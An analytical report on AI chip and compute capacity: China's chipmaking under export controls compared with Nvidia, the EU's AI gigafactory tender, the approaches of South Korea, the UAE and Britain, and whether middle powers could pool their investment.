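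With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would grow about eightfold in two years, roughly twice as fast as Nvidia's. Huawei's share would double but remain tiny. Smuggling on the scale in the table would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible. The estimates are uncertain, but even at the end of the range most favourable to Huawei, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much computing power as Huawei could with Chinese HBM.

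Huawei's individual chips are also falling further behind Nvidia's in performance, although Epoch AI expects the time lag to stay at three to four years until at least 2030. On paper, Nvidia's best chip is now about seven times as powerful as Huawei's, and in 2027 it will be about 17.5 times as powerful.

### Memory, lithography and stacked chips

CXMT is expanding its HBM production quickly. One industry estimate has it using 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Analysts disagree about how far behind China's HBM is. Epoch AI puts it two generations behind. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts it one generation behind and expects CXMT to make the next generation in 2027, though CXMT would still have to make enough of it.

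Progress in lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, is slower. Export controls stop SMIC from buying ASML's most advanced machines, so it uses older ones and prints fine patterns in several passes, which costs more and lowers output. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is adopting. By 2028 a new Chinese chip factory may be able to buy half of its tools from domestic suppliers, but probably not its advanced lithography machines. Chinese engineers reportedly had a prototype of such a machine in 2025 that hadn't yet made a working chip, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese versions to be ready until after 2030.

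Huawei hopes to get around the problem by stacking two layers of processor circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding. China has long experience in packaging chips, and export controls don't cover most of the machines used to bond the layers. Huawei is starting with phone chips because small chips are less likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, a process that produces 70% working phone chips would produce 12% working chips at the size of a large AI processor. A two-layer stack needs two working chips, so about half of the phone stacks would work, compared with about 1% of the large ones. Huawei plans its first stacked AI chip for 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to start stacking more advanced circuits.

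### Do export controls slow China down or speed it up?

McGuire argues that the controls are working. The leading American cloud companies invest seven times as much in data centres as their Chinese rivals, a gap he attributes mainly to China's shortage of chips. DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint. McGuire also calculated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200 chips in 2026, they would provide more computing power than Chinese factories could produce in any single year until at least 2028.

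In November 2026, after Washington announced new limits on chips and overseas data centres, Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). Both companies have plenty of money, so the shortage of chips is probably what holds them back.

The opposing argument is that the controls give Chinese suppliers customers they would otherwise have lost to foreign companies. Chinese experts in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) predict that American pressure will speed up China's move to domestic chips. Global Times is state-owned, but independent figures also support their prediction. Futurum finds that CXMT's quarterly revenue grew about twentyfold between early 2023 and the end of 2025. The Dutch company Besi, which makes machines for bonding chips together, earned about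 27% of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter.

Shortages could also improve Huawei's software. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading laboratories have spent years testing its limits and finding its faults. If Chinese laboratories have to use Huawei's chips, they can do the same for Huawei's software. But Epoch AI finds that this process has only just begun, and Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can.

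It is hard to say how much of the growth the controls caused. The Big Fund began eight years before the main American restrictions on AI chips, and rising memory prices increased CXMT's revenue too. Beijing also protects its chipmakers by limiting imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Beijing was approving H200 imports case by case. American licences allowed ByteDance and Tencent up to 100,000 chips each, but the companies had to keep most of them outside mainland China. McGuire had interpreted earlier Chinese refusals as a negotiating tactic to get better chips, but that explanation became less convincing when Beijing kept rationing imports after Washington had approved them.

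Legal imports still mattered. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter before it stopped shipments. Assuming a price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, with roughly 9% as much computing power as Huawei's 2026 output.

Export controls can slow China's AI laboratories now while helping its chipmakers in the long run. If the most important advances in AI come before 2030, the chip shortage will matter more, because Chinese factories can't make up for it by then. If AI develops over several decades, the United States may regret helping to create a competitor to Nvidia.

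### Europe's gigafactories

Europe can buy the chips that China can't, but it has been slow to order them. On 30 July 2026 the EU invited companies to bid to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running models. It plans four sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). All seven sites together would have at least 600,000 chips. If these matched the average Nvidia chip of 2026, they would provide about 2.3 million H100 equivalents, more than two and a half times Huawei's output for the year.

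The headline budget for the EU's planned AI gigafactories is €30 billion, or about $34.5 billion. Foo's *EU aims for seven AI gigafactories with €10 billion plan* reports that the EU and its member states would provide €10 billion and private investors at least €20 billion. Google alone will invest roughly $200 billion in 2026, which is equivalent to spending the whole gigafactory budget about every nine weeks.

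Only about €1 billion of EU money is firmly committed, and participating member states have to match it. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that another €4 billion depends on the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028. Governments will promise to buy computing time once a site is running but won't pay for construction directly, so the builders have to raise the money first. The EU's share is capped at 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, or €680 million for a site with €4 billion of equipment, and the participating states would pay at least as much as the EU.

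This design protects taxpayers if a project fails, but it leaves companies to find most of the customers. Europe has few laboratories that need 100,000 chips, so the rules let large foreign technology companies become major customers, and their services may be exempt from the EU's sovereignty conditions. Open Future, a digital policy think tank, points out that this could strengthen the companies whose dominance the programme is meant to reduce.

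The chips will also be American, as Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. European ownership of the buildings would still help in some disputes, because a foreign cloud company couldn't simply switch the machines off. But it wouldn't guarantee replacements or spare parts, so it would fall short of the EU's aim of independence from non-European governments, which Shelton (2026) describes in *EU aims to build AI gigafactories of its own*.

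The first deadline for bids was 12 November. No bids had arrived by October, when the EU postponed it to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Companies often submit large bids at the last moment, so the lack of bids three weeks before the deadline doesn't prove a lack of interest. In November the EU moved the deadline for the first of the tender's two lots again, to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed more time to approve their budgets.

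In November the telecoms companies Nokia and Telia, the cloud companies Nscale and Verda, and the energy-storage company Skeleton announced that they would bid together for an AI gigafactory. They planned to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, but had not yet chosen the Swedish location (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*).

The EU originally planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have their sites running within 18 months, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The first sites could therefore open in the second half of 2028. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's average 2026 chips would have about 390,000 H100 equivalents. By McGuire's figures, the world's largest data centre already had about 275,000 in December 2025. A European site could increase its computing power by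 installing newer chips, but so could its competitors.

The gigafactory funding also doesn't support a European AI laboratory. In September 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, which is more than the EU has firmly committed to all seven sites. If the EU wants a frontier model as well as places to train one, it will need either much larger private investments like ASML's or a separate public programme.

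### South Korea, the Emirates and Britain

In 2025 South Korea's government chose five teams to build national AI models and set them a target of 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Even a 5% gap on Epoch AI's capability index can represent more than eight months of progress.

The programme gives the teams chips and data, and drops weaker teams after regular reviews, a check that many failed state projects lacked. In January 2026 the government eliminated two teams, including one from Naver, the country's largest internet company. Naver had used part of a model from Alibaba, which broke the rule that the models should be Korean. The rule makes sense for a country that wants independence, but it prevents the teams from using one of the cheapest ways to catch up.

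Korea has money and good access to hardware. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply the government and Korean companies with more than 260,000 chips, and Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. A lack of researchers and customers is probably a bigger obstacle, since American laboratories can offer higher salaries and sell to the whole world.

The United Arab Emirates has chosen to partner with the United States, the leader in AI. In May 2025 it announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners. OpenAI and other companies are developing the first gigawatt, and the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. The US government approved the sale of 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to the country in late 2025. McGuire calculates that those chips alone have half the total processing power of the chips Huawei made that year.

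The Emirates can thus buy in one order what China's chip programme takes months to produce. But each order needs an American licence, which a later administration could refuse. The country also has its own models, such as K2 Think, a reasoning model that an Abu Dhabi university built on an open model from Alibaba. These give it a fallback, but its main strategy is to become too useful to its American partners for them to cut it off.

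Britain has spent less, but its public supercomputer is already running. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, cost £225 million and opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. It is valuable to university researchers, who could not afford such a machine themselves. But at its 2026 rate, Nvidia makes that much computing power in about two hours. The government has promised up to £2 billion for public computing by 2030 and £500 million for a unit that supports British AI companies. These sums could buy independence in a few fields, such as AI for science or defence, but they are far too small to fund a frontier laboratory. High electricity prices also make Britain less attractive for large data centres.

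### Could middle powers build AI together?

These countries could afford much more by pooling their money. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada have a combined GDP of about $35 trillion, which is larger than that of the United States. Matching the investment of the four largest American technology companies would cost them about 2.1% of their combined GDP. They are also home to ASML, the Korean memory makers and many Japanese suppliers of chipmaking materials, so they could bargain with Washington over access to chips.

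The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. It would be a public research institution with its own large data centres, open to countries outside the EU, and would cost more than €30 billion over its first three years. That is close to the budget of the gigafactories, but one institution would control the money and the research programme. In January 2026 Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, called on middle powers to work together so that they wouldn't have to choose between great powers and giant technology companies.

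The obstacle is getting the partners to agree on where to build, who runs the laboratory, who may use its models, and what to do if Washington threatens to withhold chips from those who join. A frontier model would have obvious commercial and military value, unlike the discoveries that CERN's members share. Even the EU, which already has common institutions and a common budget, had to postpone the gigafactory tender while governments found their share of the money.

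A smaller agreement would be easier to reach. Middle powers could buy computing time together, keep a shared open-weight model up to date, or agree that none of them would accept worse terms from an American supplier than the others get. This wouldn't put them at the frontier, but it would make them harder to pressure individually.

### How much time the money has bought

The United Arab Emirates' experience suggests that a late entrant can save years by buying technology when a supplier is willing to sell it. The country planned to open its first large site about a year and a half after announcing it, using chips that Nvidia and TSMC had taken decades to learn to make. Britain and South Korea have bought the same technology, and all three countries still depend on their suppliers for the next generation of chips.

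China has had to replace the supplier, and state spending has produced results much more slowly there. After 12 years of the Big Fund, China's best AI chips are still three to four years behind Nvidia's. They would probably be much further behind without the money, since keeping the lag constant means improving about as fast as Nvidia. But Epoch AI's projections give little reason to expect spending to shorten the lag this decade. China's laboratories got much closer to the frontier, mostly with private money, while they could still use American chips and learn from American models.

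In Europe, deciding on gigafactories has taken longer than building them should. The European Commission announced its plan in February 2025, and the first gigafactory could open about three and a half years later. Only 18 months of that is for getting a chosen site into operation, and the rest is for passing a regulation, approving budgets and choosing bidders. If frontier training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would grow about 280-fold over the whole period, but only about 11-fold over the 18 months. The EU could therefore gain more by committing the same money two years earlier than by doubling the budget now.
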